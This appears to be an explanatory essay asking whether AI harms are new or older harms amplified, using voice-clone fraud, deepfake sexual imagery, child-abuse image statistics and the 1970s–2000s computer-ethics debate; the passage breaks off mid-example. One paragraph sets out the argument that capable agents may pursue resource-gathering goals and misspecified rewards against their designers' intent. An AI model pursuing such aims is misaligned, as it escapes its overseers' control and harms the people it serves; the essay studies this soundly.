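# Are the harms of AI new, or older harms made larger?

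## The dispute and the words it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking. They write and translate, recognise faces and voices, rank job applicants and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. These systems do harm as well as good, and researchers disagree about how much of the harm is new. Some hold that AI mostly makes existing problems larger, such as surveillance, manipulation and inequality, while others hold that it also causes harms with no earlier counterpart. The answer affects which past cases lawmakers learn from, what researchers study, and whether courts and regulators can work with the rules they have.

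### One fraud, described twice

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives outside Tampa, Florida, answered a call and heard what sounded like her daughter crying. The voice said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car while texting. A man claiming to be her lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail and warned Brightwell not to tell the bank what it was for. She put the money in a box and handed it to a driver who came to the house, according to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*. A caller later demanded another $30,000, claiming the unborn child had died. Brightwell discovered the scam when her real daughter texted her own son, who was with Brightwell. Brightwell told reporters that she and her husband had recently retired and that the money was their savings, as quoted in Truță (2025), *Florida Woman Loses $15K to AI Voice Scam Mimicking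 Daughter in Distress*.

Almost nothing in this story is new. On this view, the criminals replaced an actor with software and kept the rest of the scam. In 2023 the FBI, the US federal investigative agency, warned of "grandparent scams" that work the same way. A caller poses as a grandchild in jail after a car accident, sometimes one involving a pregnant woman. An accomplice plays the attorney, the victim is told to keep quiet, and a courier collects the cash. A second demand follows, supposedly because somebody has died. The warning does not mention AI. The FBI had been receiving reports of the scam since 2008, according to East County Magazine's *The Grandparent Scam* (2012). 10News' *The No. 1 way scammers defrauded Americans in 2018* describes a woman who lost the same sum, $15,000, to a caller who claimed to be her granddaughter and to need money to get out of jail. In 2018 the FTC,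 the US consumer-protection agency, put twelve months of reported losses to people posing as relatives and friends at $41 million.

The other account starts from the voice. "I know my daughter's cry," Brightwell said. A fraudster without cloning software has to hope that sobs and panic will hide a stranger's voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, measured roughly how much the software helps. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. The median listener mistook the clone for the real speaker in 83% of pairs, but mistook two different people with similar voices for the same person in only 11%. A second group heard single clips and recognised the clones as artificial 61% of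 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These listeners were calm and did not know the speakers, so we cannot infer how a frightened mother would do. Still, the gap between 11% and 83% is large, and fraudsters can now clone a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, as Duffy explains in *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise*.

The FBI uses both descriptions. In its crime report for 2025, it warned of fraud at a scale "previously impossible" and of new takes on existing crimes, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in that report, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Distress calls in a relative's cloned voice accounted for a little over $5 million of those losses, less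 than one per cent.

FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* reported that detectives had not publicly confirmed that anyone used AI on Brightwell, and the AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* entry qualifies the claim with "purportedly". This doubt slightly supports the first telling, because the older method produces the same loss and we cannot tell from the loss alone which method the callers used.

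### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, compared with how they would otherwise have fared. Judging a harm therefore usually means judging a counterfactual, or what would have happened without some event. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the standard wording: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls this the most widely accepted definition. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) reprints an abstract in which the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, a recent critic of such accounts, grants that they are dominant.

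Brightwell's case calls for two such comparisons, and people who argue about AI often have different ones in mind. She would have kept her $15,000 if the gang had never called, so the call plainly harmed her. Without the cloning software, the gang might still have called using a human mimic, and she might or might not have paid. How much of the harm is due to AI depends on this second comparison. Medicine has the same difficulty in choosing a comparison. *Counterfactual harm* suggests comparing a drug with a placebo, but a negligent decision with standard care.

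The test also has a known flaw. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died either way, so the simple test implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The proposed repair is to model each causal route separately and identify which one led to the death. The same problem arises if a second gang, with no software, would have phoned Brightwell an hour later and taken the same money. The simple test then implies that the first gang did no harm, which few people would accept. "It would have happened anyway" is therefore a good argument about how much risk a technology adds (its marginal risk), but a poor argument that the technology did no harm in a given case.

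Safety engineers also distinguish hazards from risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, uses nearly the same definitions. A voice-cloning service open to anyone with $5 is a hazard. The risk to a retired couple is the chance that a scam call using a cloned voice succeeds, combined with how much they would lose. The harm is the emptied savings account. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applies the distinction in *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025). It classes the case as an incident because the woman actually lost money and suffered distress.

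Amplification is an increase in the scale, frequency, reach or severity of a harm that existed before the technology. Suppose, using invented rates, that a gang makes 1,000 scam calls and one in 200 succeeds. If each success brings $9,000, the median loss the FTC found for victims aged 70 and over who mailed cash, the gang takes $45,000. If automation allows 10,000 calls and cloned voices raise the success rate to one in 50, the gang takes $1.8 million, which is forty times as much, but the type of loss is the same.

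### The systems in question

Both sides are arguing about AI as it stands at the end of 2026. Many systems now work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the software takes a series of steps towards it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says agents differ from earlier generative AI because they "can act", with direct effects on the systems they connect to. In February, Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, agents were often finishing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. At least 700 million people a week used the leading systems at the start of the year, and more do now. AI also does research work. New models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found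 in some critical software by over 1,000%. Developers also use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, so human operators may struggle to check the supervision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates misuse and crime as a source of substantial actual harm, with incident numbers rising rapidly.

### The two theses

The continuity thesis is the claim that AI's harms are chiefly older harms made larger, more frequent or cheaper to cause. In its strongest form, the thesis is that the harms may be grave and their growth enormous, but the interests harmed and the motives of those who profit are familiar, so history is the best guide to what comes next. Historians of technology tend to argue this way, as do writers who call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. Makrehchi (2025) summarises the reasoning in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. Steam engines,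 electricity and computers also did damage as they spread, and institutions adapted, though slowly. On this view, bias, misinformation and accidents are serious, but audits, incentives and law can manage them.

Critical scholars of race and class also see AI's harms as continuous with older ones, but they are less hopeful than the historian, who expects institutions to adapt. They regard those institutions as part of the problem. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five themes, including demeaning portrayals of groups, unfair allocation of resources, and systems that work worse for some people than for others. They write that algorithmic systems reinforce and amplify social inequalities unless designers deliberately aim at equity. They draw on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who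 argues that algorithms often adopt the norms and power structures around them. They finished collecting material in July 2022, before chatbots reached a mass public, so their review could hardly have covered harms specific to the agents of 2026.

The discontinuity thesis is the claim that some harms of AI, though not all, differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. The best version of the thesis accepts that the Brightwell case is not one of these new harms. Its main supporters are researchers on advanced AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual argument. As systems become more capable they gain agency, meaning the ability to take sequences of actions towards distant goals without human supervision. Their goals may then conflict with human flourishing, partly because gathering resources helps with almost any goal. This would be a case of misalignment,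 in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Present systems already give small examples, in which a machine pursues a badly specified reward instead of what its designers wanted. If the argument holds, AI poses risks of its own, beyond those posed by the people who use it. The most disputable step is the one from greater agency to conflicting goals, because examples from training show that such conflict is possible without showing that it will be common or grave.

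Some philosophers and lawyers base their case for discontinuity on responsibility. In *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, de Kok argues that harm from medical AI needs its own category, separate from iatrogenic harm, the injury that medical care itself causes. A surgeon's slip is one person's act, whereas harm from a hospital algorithm results from data, design and institutional habit together, so no single person is clearly responsible for it. The leading example is a program that predicted patients' needs from past spending and so overlooked more than half of the Black patients with complex conditions. A continuity scholar would reply that the spending was biased before anyone wrote the program. Both are right, de Kok about responsibility and the continuity scholar about the source of the bias.

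As worded, the two theses can both be true, since one says "chiefly" and the other says "some". Makrehchi ends up roughly there, with AI governable in its median effects and possibly without precedent in its worst ones. He also proposes five tests of which regime we are in:

- whether simple trends still predict how well models perform
- whether systems improve themselves without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm
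- whether computing power, energy and data still limit growth
- whether jobs, schools and law adapt within years

These are sensible things to watch, but they track how fast AI advances and how well people can control it. A slow, well-governed technology could still injure people in a way nobody had suffered before.

Researchers still disagree about how large and how serious the unprecedented part is, and how much attention it deserves. This dispute already affects what reports cover. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They point out that other bodies assess those broader concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think such divisions are unfortunate because a field's boundaries help determine whom policymakers listen to. The boundaries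 are also unclear. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) puts "malicious use" on its list of risks that AI ethics researchers study and "malicious deepfake" on its list for AI safety researchers, and Brightwell's caller would fit either list.

### Three claims in one word

When people call an AI harm "new", they may mean that the injury is new, that the way it comes about is new, or that it requires a new response. They often switch between these meanings. Variations on the telephone fraud show that each can be true without the other two.

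By Brightwell's account, someone used a copy of her daughter's voice to take her savings. Losing money to a liar is an old harm, though the copied voice is a new way to cause it. The response need not be new. In 2018 the FTC advised people to call the relative on a known number or check with someone else in the family. Duffy gives much the same advice in 2026, and a message from the real daughter ended this fraud.

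A scam could also keep the human impersonator and the script of 2008, and use software only to find and dial numbers. The FBI received a little over 195 complaints about grandparent scams in the first nine months of 2023. If automated dialling raised that to 195 an hour, each victim would lose what victims have always lost, and for the same reason, but detectives who trace couriers one at a time could no longer cope. Only the response would have to be new. Banks, for example, might have to hold large cash withdrawals for a day. The term "sexual harassment", which appeared in the 1970s, also changed the response to an old wrong, without any technology. People committed the wrong in the same ways as before, but the name turned private grievances into recognised injustices and helped to bring reforms. De Kok cites this as a precedent for naming a new category of AI harm. It is a fair precedent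 for a new name, but it gives no reason to think that the injury is new.

The remaining combination is harder to imagine. Suppose that the daughter had lost her speech to illness and spoke through a synthetic copy of her own voice, and that a thief tricked her into revealing a password and took the copy. The trick is decades old, existing law on computer crime would cover it, and the first remedy is to change the password. But she has lost control of her only voice to someone who can now speak in it, and it is hard to find anyone before voice cloning who suffered quite the same loss. A sceptic will call this identity theft, and whether that is right depends on how broadly one describes the loss.

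## What it can mean to call a harm new

If a thief takes the synthetic voice a woman relies on to speak, her injury can accurately be called the loss of "control of her only voice", which is new, or "identity theft", which is old. Before choosing between these descriptions, it helps to settle which kind of newness is in question. The injury, its cause or the response it calls for may be new. The harm may also reach people it never used to reach, or become far more common.

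### Five senses, with a test for each

A harm can be new in any of five senses. Each has a yes-or-no test, and a yes means the harm is new in that sense.

1. A new interest: does the harm set back an interest that nothing had set back before the technology? One earlier victim with the same loss is enough for a no.
2. A new causal route: between the act and the injury, is there a step that nobody could have taken before?
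3. A new kind of perpetrator or victim: can we describe, without mentioning the technology, a group who now commit or suffer the harm and could not have done so before?
4. A new scale: has the number, reach or severity of cases passed some multiple of the old level, fixed before anyone looks at the figures?
5. A new failure of remedies: does a remedy that worked on older cases fail when people apply it unchanged to the new ones?

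The first test, whether a harm sets back a new interest, is the easiest to abuse. According to *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024), most writers on algorithmic harm who define harm follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating it as a setback to interests. For Feinberg, an interest is anything in which a person has a stake. People can have a stake in almost anything, so someone looking for a new interest will always find one, such as an interest in keeping one's holiday photographs out of a neural network. The test is useful only if we can describe the interest without mentioning the technology.

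If a harm is new by one test, that implies little about the others. The motor car gave bank robbers a new way to escape, but the banks suffered the same kind of loss as before. A harm that is new only in scale is what the continuity thesis predicts, unless the growth passes a threshold beyond which the harm works differently. The fifth test covers only remedies that used to work, so a remedy that was already failing does not count. Only the first test bears directly on whether the injury itself differs in kind.

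### The level of description

All five tests depend on how one words the harm. Brightwell's loss can be described as "deception", which is as old as speech, or as "deception with a voice clone from a $5-a-month service", which nobody suffered before such services existed. Both descriptions fit the event, so people can get the answer they want by choosing their words, perhaps without noticing.

Whether a harm counts as new can depend on how broadly it is described. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues to list nine broad categories of harm and 69 narrower ones. A case can fit one of the nine but none of the 69. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* describes the harm broadly. It argues that deepfakes (realistic faked recordings of real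 people) return us to an old condition, because people had good reason to doubt pictures and written reports before photography existed, and photographic trickery is not new. This argument is persuasive about trust in images, but less useful for understanding the harm to a woman in a faked sexual video whose viewers all know it is fake.

Is any level the right one? One proposal is to look for the level at which remedies and moral reasons stop carrying over. We take an old case and a new one, and ask whether what we would do about the first, and why we would condemn it, also hold for the second. Two frauds that use successive versions of the same voice software differ in nothing that matters to a bank or a court, so a description that includes the version number is too narrow. "Deception" is too broad, because ringing the relative back stops a cloned-voice scam and does nothing about a forged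 painting. (The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson's idea that such cases are new species of an old genus is a close relative of this proposal.)

A lack of legal remedy can't by itself make a harm new, because remedies differ from place to place. *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’* (McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton, 2017) pointed out that Scotland's 2016 law on intimate images covered digitally altered ones, but English law did not. If a harm were new wherever the law offered no remedy, the same faked photograph would have been an old harm in Gretna and a new one a few miles south in Carlisle. The gap came from how the English law was drafted, and one added line could close it. We could count a harm as new only if no competent redrafting would provide a remedy, though lawyers will disagree about which harms those are.

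Moral reasons can be more or less general. "Respect people's wishes" applies to nearly every kind of mistreatment, so if we use that reason, hardly any harm is new. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, runs into this problem when applying Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. The principle condemns deepfakes made without consent, but only because they override the victim's will, which many other wrongs also do. To identify a distinct wrong, De Ruiter therefore adds a narrower reason, the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people do not merely have bodies but are their bodies.

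Sometimes the reasons for condemning an older harm also apply to a newer one but the existing remedies do not, or the other way round. "Upskirting" means photographing under someone's clothes in public without consent. The reasons for condemning it are much the same as for spying on someone in a changing room, but voyeurism laws generally missed it because they protected people doing something private, which walking round a supermarket is not. With AI-generated images of child abuse, the remedies can apply when one of the main reasons does not. UK law treats these images as photographs when nobody can tell them from real ones, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a data report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that finds such material and has it removed. But one of the main reasons for condemning a photograph, that somebody abused a child to make it,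 does not apply to a wholly synthetic image, although other reasons do.

Probably no single level suits every purpose. A legislator needs the level at which statutes stop working, while a philosopher needs the level at which reasons change, so they may disagree about the same picture without either being wrong. The proposal is still useful because it turns a quarrel over wording into questions people can investigate, such as whether a given remedy still works.

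### Intimate images of real people

AI-generated intimate images are a good case for the five tests because researchers had described the older version of the harm shortly before the new one appeared. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfake" posted videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces into pornographic scenes. De Ruiter recounts that an app followed within months and that people used it on friends and classmates. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was producing sexualised images of women on demand. Hundreds of these images spread across the platform within days, according to Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*.

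In March 2017, months before the Reddit posts, McGlynn and colleagues published an account of "sexualised photoshopping", in which someone edits a picture so that a real person seems to be taking part in pornography. They reported that viewers often could not detect the edits and that some websites made such pictures to order. They also cited a 2013 estimate that about 12% of sexual images shared without consent had been edited. Any features these photoshopped pictures already had therefore did not originate with AI.

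The argument for continuity starts with Liz Kelly, a feminist researcher who in 1988 described sexual violence as a continuum. By this she meant both a series of events that pass into one another and are hard to tell apart, and a "basic common character" shared by events that look different, such as the intrusion, threat and force that men use to control women. McGlynn and colleagues applied both meanings to what they call image-based sexual abuse, which includes leaked pictures, hidden cameras, blackmail and photoshopping. The images are all sexual, most victims are women and most perpetrators men, the abuse violates dignity and sexual autonomy, and the press and the law play it down. Mahr extends the argument to deepfakes, which on this view carry old misogyny into new infrastructure.

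Kelly's first meaning supports continuity less than it seems to. A child becomes an adult gradually, at no exact date, yet children and adults still differ. Her second meaning is stronger, but it depends on how broadly the harms are described, and McGlynn and colleagues deliberately described them broadly. They wanted a concept flexible enough to include new methods of abuse, because laws written around one method kept failing to cover the next. That is a good reason to treat the cases together, but it leaves open whether any of them is new in one of the five senses.

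#### Interests and wrongs

De Ruiter makes the best case that deepfakes set back a new interest. De Ruiter argues that people have a right to digital self-representation, meaning that others may not manipulate realistic digital data of their face or voice to show them in ways they would object to. Faces and voices matter because other people know us by them, which makes a faked video hard to disown. Kate, a woman who found her face in one, described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" According to De Ruiter, a sexual deepfake would wrong its target even if nobody else ever saw it, so the wrong cannot be only damage to reputation. It also differs somewhat from the wrong of "revenge porn", the sharing of real intimate pictures, typically by a former partner, because the victim of revenge porn did not consent to the sharing, while the victim of a deepfake did not consent to the insertion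 of her face.

But de Ruiter also grants that the distress, humiliation and damaged reputation are likely to be the same in both cases. That concession is close to decisive for the first test. Diberardino and colleagues follow Feinberg in separating harms from wrongs. An employer who uses software to decide, with good justification, whom to lay off harms the worker but may not wrong her, and some wrongs set back no one's interests. De Ruiter has identified a distinct wrong, which is not the same as a new harm. McGlynn and colleagues had already written that a woman whose image is photoshopped loses the freedom to choose how others see her sexual self. De Ruiter's right may be new, but it protects very nearly the same interest, which people already had when the editing was done by hand.

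Kate did see a difference. She said that a photoshopped picture is static and can be obviously fake, but that when she watched her own face react and move, she panicked at having no control. Her account is good evidence that video hurts more. But McGlynn and colleagues report that edits were often undetectable, which counts against the idea that still pictures did little damage. Greater pain from the same loss is also a difference of scale.

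Two other accounts attribute the novelty to the technique. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) describes "frankenporn", in which software fuses parts of different women into a pliable figure who cannot consent because she does not exist. Yet an Australian women's organisation had already warned in 2016 about sexual pictures assembled from photographs of several women. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that people have a legitimate interest in authority over how others use their image, and that this interest gives them a right against the "algorithmic conscription" of their identity. The word "algorithmic" separates this wrong from permissible ways of borrowing a likeness. It also means that, by definition, nobody could have committed the wrong before the algorithms existed, although a skilled retoucher in 1990 could have overridden the same authority.

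Philosophers have also asked why secretly making such a video for oneself should be worse than a private fantasy. One possible answer is that the practice as a whole is wrong because it degrades women as a group, even where no single video injures anyone. If that is right, the interest at stake is women's equal standing, which is much older than the camera. On the evidence so far, the answer to the first test is no.

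#### Means and people

The answer to the second test is yes for video and no for still pictures. In the method de Ruiter describes, two neural networks work against each other. A generator produces footage, and a discriminator compares it with real footage of the person and rejects whatever does not match. Repeated rejection makes the output more convincing. When researchers publish a telltale sign of fakes, such as unnatural blinking, developers can make the discriminator check for it. Previously, hardly anyone outside a film studio could have produced a moving, reacting copy of a stranger's face from publicly available pictures, whereas a patient retoucher could fake a still picture by hand. This difference helps explain why Mahr can call deepfakes both a continuation of old abuse and "a new mode of symbolic violence", since the two descriptions are compatible if the means are new but the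 interest is old.

The kinds of people involved have not changed much. Most victims are still women, and most perpetrators are still men. DeepNude, an app that produced fake nudes from ordinary photographs, worked properly only on women because its developers had trained it only on women's bodies. People were already using Photoshop to make fake nudes of women who had never posed for an intimate picture, so these women are not a new group of victims. Perpetrators with no editing skill are not new either, since they could already order fake nudes from websites.

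The company is a stronger candidate. Platforms used to host pictures that users had made elsewhere, but X supplied both the tool that made the Grok images and the site where people viewed them. French and Indian officials announced investigations. The third test is partly met if a firm in that position counts as a perpetrator, and not met otherwise.

#### Numbers

The most regular counts concern children. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more criminal AI content than in the year before. That rise would be too small to make the harm new under almost any test of scale. But IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos in 2025, a rise of 26,362%, which implies only 13 in 2024. If the IWF counted both years in the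 same way, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third.

Still images then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 of them in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, and that girls appeared in 98% of those for which it recorded age and gender. (The IWF's own data report gives 4,586 for 2025.) The 2026 pace is about 2.8 times that of 2025. If we require a tenfold increase to call a harm new, the videos qualify but the still images don't.

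The result also depends on the baseline. In 2025, the IWF added 317,101 new images and videos of all kinds to its hash list, a set of digital fingerprints used to recognise known abuse material, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The year's AI-generated material equals about 2.5% of that number. The harm has grown enormously if it is described as "AI videos of child abuse", but AI has made it grow only slightly if it is described as "images of child abuse". Choosing a multiple in advance therefore does not remove the level-of-description problem.

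Not all of these images show real children, although the IWF says the videos often do. The number of children who report pictures of themselves is a better guide. By early October 2026, a service called Report Remove had received 420 reports that year from children who believed someone had faked or altered pictures of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes the material as suspected AI "or otherwise manipulated", so some of it may have been edited without AI.

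For adults, the most quoted figures are percentages. The security company Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and a 2023 survey by the technology blog Security Hero found 98%. These figures show what people use the technology for, but not whether the abuse has reached a new scale, because a percentage can stay the same while the total number of videos grows a hundredfold.

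#### Remedies

Several remedies were failing before AI arrived. *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’* recounts that when one of its authors asked for English law to cover photoshopped images, a minister replied that these could not do the same degree of harm as records of real events. Mahr notes that Britain has since banned deepfake pornography, but that prosecutions remain rare because perpetrators are hard to identify and often live in another jurisdiction. Victims of revenge porn faced the same problems. Automated filters work badly on both deepfakes and leaked photographs because nothing in a picture shows whether the person agreed to it.

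Two failures look more recent. People who never took an intimate picture used to be fairly safe from this kind of abuse, but now anyone with an app can commit it using an ordinary photograph. In October 2026 the IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency urged parents to limit the photographs of their children that they post publicly. Mahr objects to such advice for adults because women would have to withdraw from public life to follow it. Hash lists also fall short, because they catch copies of known images and a newly generated image is not yet on any list. Both remedies did some good against older cases, so the answer to the fifth test is a qualified yes.

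The case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, shows where the line would fall under the proposal about levels. In 2018 someone circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in retaliation for her activism. Few people believed it was real, Mahr writes, but she received a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats anyway. The fraud against Brightwell ended when a text from her daughter exposed the lie, but exposing the lie did little for Ayyub. Although both cases involve a fake of a real person, Ayyub's needs, such as having the video taken down and the perpetrators prosecuted, are those of a woman in a photoshopped picture. If remedies and reasons determine the level, the important boundary is between fraud and sexual abuse, as it was before AI.

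### Harms older than their names

People can suffer a harm long before anyone names it, as women did with sexual harassment. The word "deepfake" came into use around 2017, but that does not show that the harm began then. Kelly made naming a central part of her research because the legal codes and academic categories of the time did not reflect what women told her. She looked for what their experiences had in common to find the right names for them. A woman without a word for what a man has done to her is still injured, and she will also struggle to explain it to an employer or the police.

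We can test whether a harm is new or only newly named by asking whether people from before the name existed would recognise their own case in its definition. McGlynn and Rackley developed the term "image-based sexual abuse" around 2015. The women whose private pictures hackers spread in 2014 would have recognised their case in it, as would anyone filmed through a bathroom window in an earlier decade. Women in photoshopped pictures would recognise most of what "deepfake" covers, but they would not recognise the moving face in a deepfake video.

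A bad name for a harm can itself do damage. "Revenge porn" suggests a vengeful former partner, and England's 2015 offence required an intention to cause distress. Someone who shared intimate pictures for money, or to amuse his friends, could fall outside the offence. McGlynn and colleagues object to the name partly for this reason, and partly because "porn" implies that the victim chose to take part.

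The names given to harms also affect the evidence about their scale, because people can only report a harm under the categories available. A police force that had no category for edited pictures in 2013 and has one for deepfakes in 2026 will record an increase, whether or not the harm became more common.

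## The earlier dispute over computers

In 1976, while teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, Walter Maner noticed that cases often changed when a computer was involved. Some of the resulting problems seemed wholly new to him. He proposed a field called "computer ethics" to study problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* (2001). Deborah Johnson, a colleague in his department, went through his examples with him and disagreed. She accepted that computers gave old problems a new twist, but did not think they created wholly new ones.

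The argument lasted about thirty years and drew in many other philosophers. (Lawyers such as Frank Easterbrook, Lawrence Lessig and Ryan Calo had a similar argument about the internet and robots.) It is much the same as the dispute over AI. An "aggravated" problem is an old one amplified, while the discontinuity thesis requires problems that were "created". But the philosophers were also arguing about whether computer ethics deserved its own courses and journals, so some of their arguments are more about academic fields than about harm.

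### Policy vacuums

Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, argued that computers raise more moral questions than toasters do because they are logically malleable. People can shape them to do any activity that can be described in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. He thought their low price and abundance explained little, since pencils are cheap and abundant too. Because computers are so general, people keep finding that they can do things they could not do before, and often there is no rule about whether they should, a gap Moor called a policy vacuum.

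Sometimes writing a rule is enough, but often people disagree about what kind of thing the rule would govern, a problem Moor called a conceptual muddle. His example is a law to protect computer programs. A program might be an idea, which nobody can own, the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, or a process, which patents cover. Until someone decides which it is, we can't tell which existing law applies. Some wrongs involving computers don't raise this problem, such as stealing computers from an office, which is ordinary burglary.

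Moor expected the muddles to multiply as computers spread. At first, people would use computers for standard jobs and ask how well the computers did them. Later, computers would become part of the jobs themselves, and people would ask what those jobs were. In the 1984 US presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Computers had been counting votes for years, but the projections raised the question of whether an election is fair if some voters hear the projected winner before they vote.

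Moor's terms lasted, and *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, a chapter in a later edition of Johnson's textbook, presents them as the "standard account". But a policy vacuum, like a missing legal remedy, does not by itself make an injury new. When organisations first stored files on mainframes, no law or policy governed who could read them. Rules soon followed, but reading someone's private papers without permission had been wrong long before then.

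### New species of old problems

In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson (2001) proposed that the moral issues around computers are new species of traditional ones. They always involve familiar ideas, such as privacy, harm and responsibility, but the computer adds some feature that makes the usual norms hard to apply. She argued that without these familiar ideas, we would not recognise the issue as a moral one. If aliens behaved strangely among us, we could call their behaviour wrong only if it resembled something we already condemn, such as killing or lying.

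This argument shows only that every new moral problem must have something in common with old ones at some level of description. A supporter of the discontinuity thesis can accept that, because a harm could connect with our idea of injury and still be one that nobody had suffered before.

Johnson's main example is the ownership of software. People had argued about property for centuries, and patents, copyright and trade secrecy all existed before computers. But software can be copied without taking anything from the person who holds the original, and nobody had previously tried to own a series of steps written in ones and zeros. Lawyers disagreed about whether a program was an expression, a machine process or a series of "mental steps" that a person could in principle think through and nobody should own. Johnson holds that there was no right answer to discover. Policy makers partly determined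 what software is when they decided that copyright applied to it and, later, that patents applied to some programs.

She uses the example against what she calls the traditionalist account, on which we extend existing norms to the new technology. She accepts that people reason this way and are right to use what they have learned. She objects to doing it mechanically, because the choice of comparison can settle the moral question before anyone has argued about it. An email might be like a postcard, a letter or a phone call, and we expect a different degree of privacy from each. Anyone who extends norms mechanically also assumes that nothing is ever really new and that our present arrangements are ideal. Many early computer users hoped that everyone could have software freely, since copying it took nothing from anyone. A judge who treated programs as ordinary property from the start would have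 dismissed that possibility without considering it.

Johnson's view is therefore less conservative than the phrase "new species of traditional moral issues" suggests. She also separates what computers make possible from what they only make easier. Someone alone in a room can now press a few keys and release a virus that disrupts thousands of lives, an act that was incomprehensible before computers. A company could have filmed its employees' every movement without computers, but it would have been difficult and expensive.

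Moor, in *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* (1998), thought that even this view gave too little weight to novelty, because a new species of problem can change the genus it belongs to. Early in the twentieth century, an attempt to copyright piano rolls failed because people could not read them. In the 1960s, programmers began submitting printouts of their programs for copyright. People could read the printouts, but the programmers wanted to protect the version inside the machine. Copyright law later expanded to cover programs that only machines can read, and then chips. Moor argued that by then the concept of copyright itself had changed.

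He is right that the legal category changed, but the reason for it changed much less. A novelist in 1750 and a programmer in 1975 both wanted protection from people who could easily copy what had taken a great deal of work.

### Maner's argument

Maner (1999), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, a revised version of a paper he had published in 1996, defended the stronger claim that computers can create entirely new ethical issues. He had once thought that problems merely aggravated by computers deserved special status too, but he had given that up. His argument goes roughly as follows:

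1. An ethical issue is unique to computing if it meets three conditions: computers are involved in a primary and essential way, the issue exploits some property that only computers have, and it would not have arisen without them.
2. We can show that computers are essential to an issue by showing that it has no satisfactory analogy without a computer.
3. A satisfactory analogy must use a machine that is not a computer, and it must let us readily transfer our moral intuitions to the computer case.
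4. Some issues have no such analogy.
5. Those issues are therefore unique to computing.
6. Without analogies to guide us, we have to discover new moral values, principles and policies, so the issues deserve separate study.

Two of these steps are less rigorous than they seem. Maner lets an issue meet the last condition in step 1 if it would not have arisen "in its present, highly altered form". Nearly every technology passes that test. Cars, for example, changed how robbers escape. Step 3 accepts only machines as comparisons, and he gives no reason for this. People get their moral intuitions from dealing with clerks, doctors, dogs and neighbours at least as much as from dealing with machines.

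#### The hospital that ran out of days

Computers of the period often stored whole numbers in "words" of 16 bits. With one bit used for the sign, the largest number that fits is 2^15 − 1, or 32,767. A hospital system in Washington, D.C. kept track of the date by counting the days since 1 January 1900. By 1 January 1989 the count was 32,507. On 19 September, 261 days later, it reached 32,768, one more than the maximum. The whole system collapsed, and staff had to work by hand for a long time.

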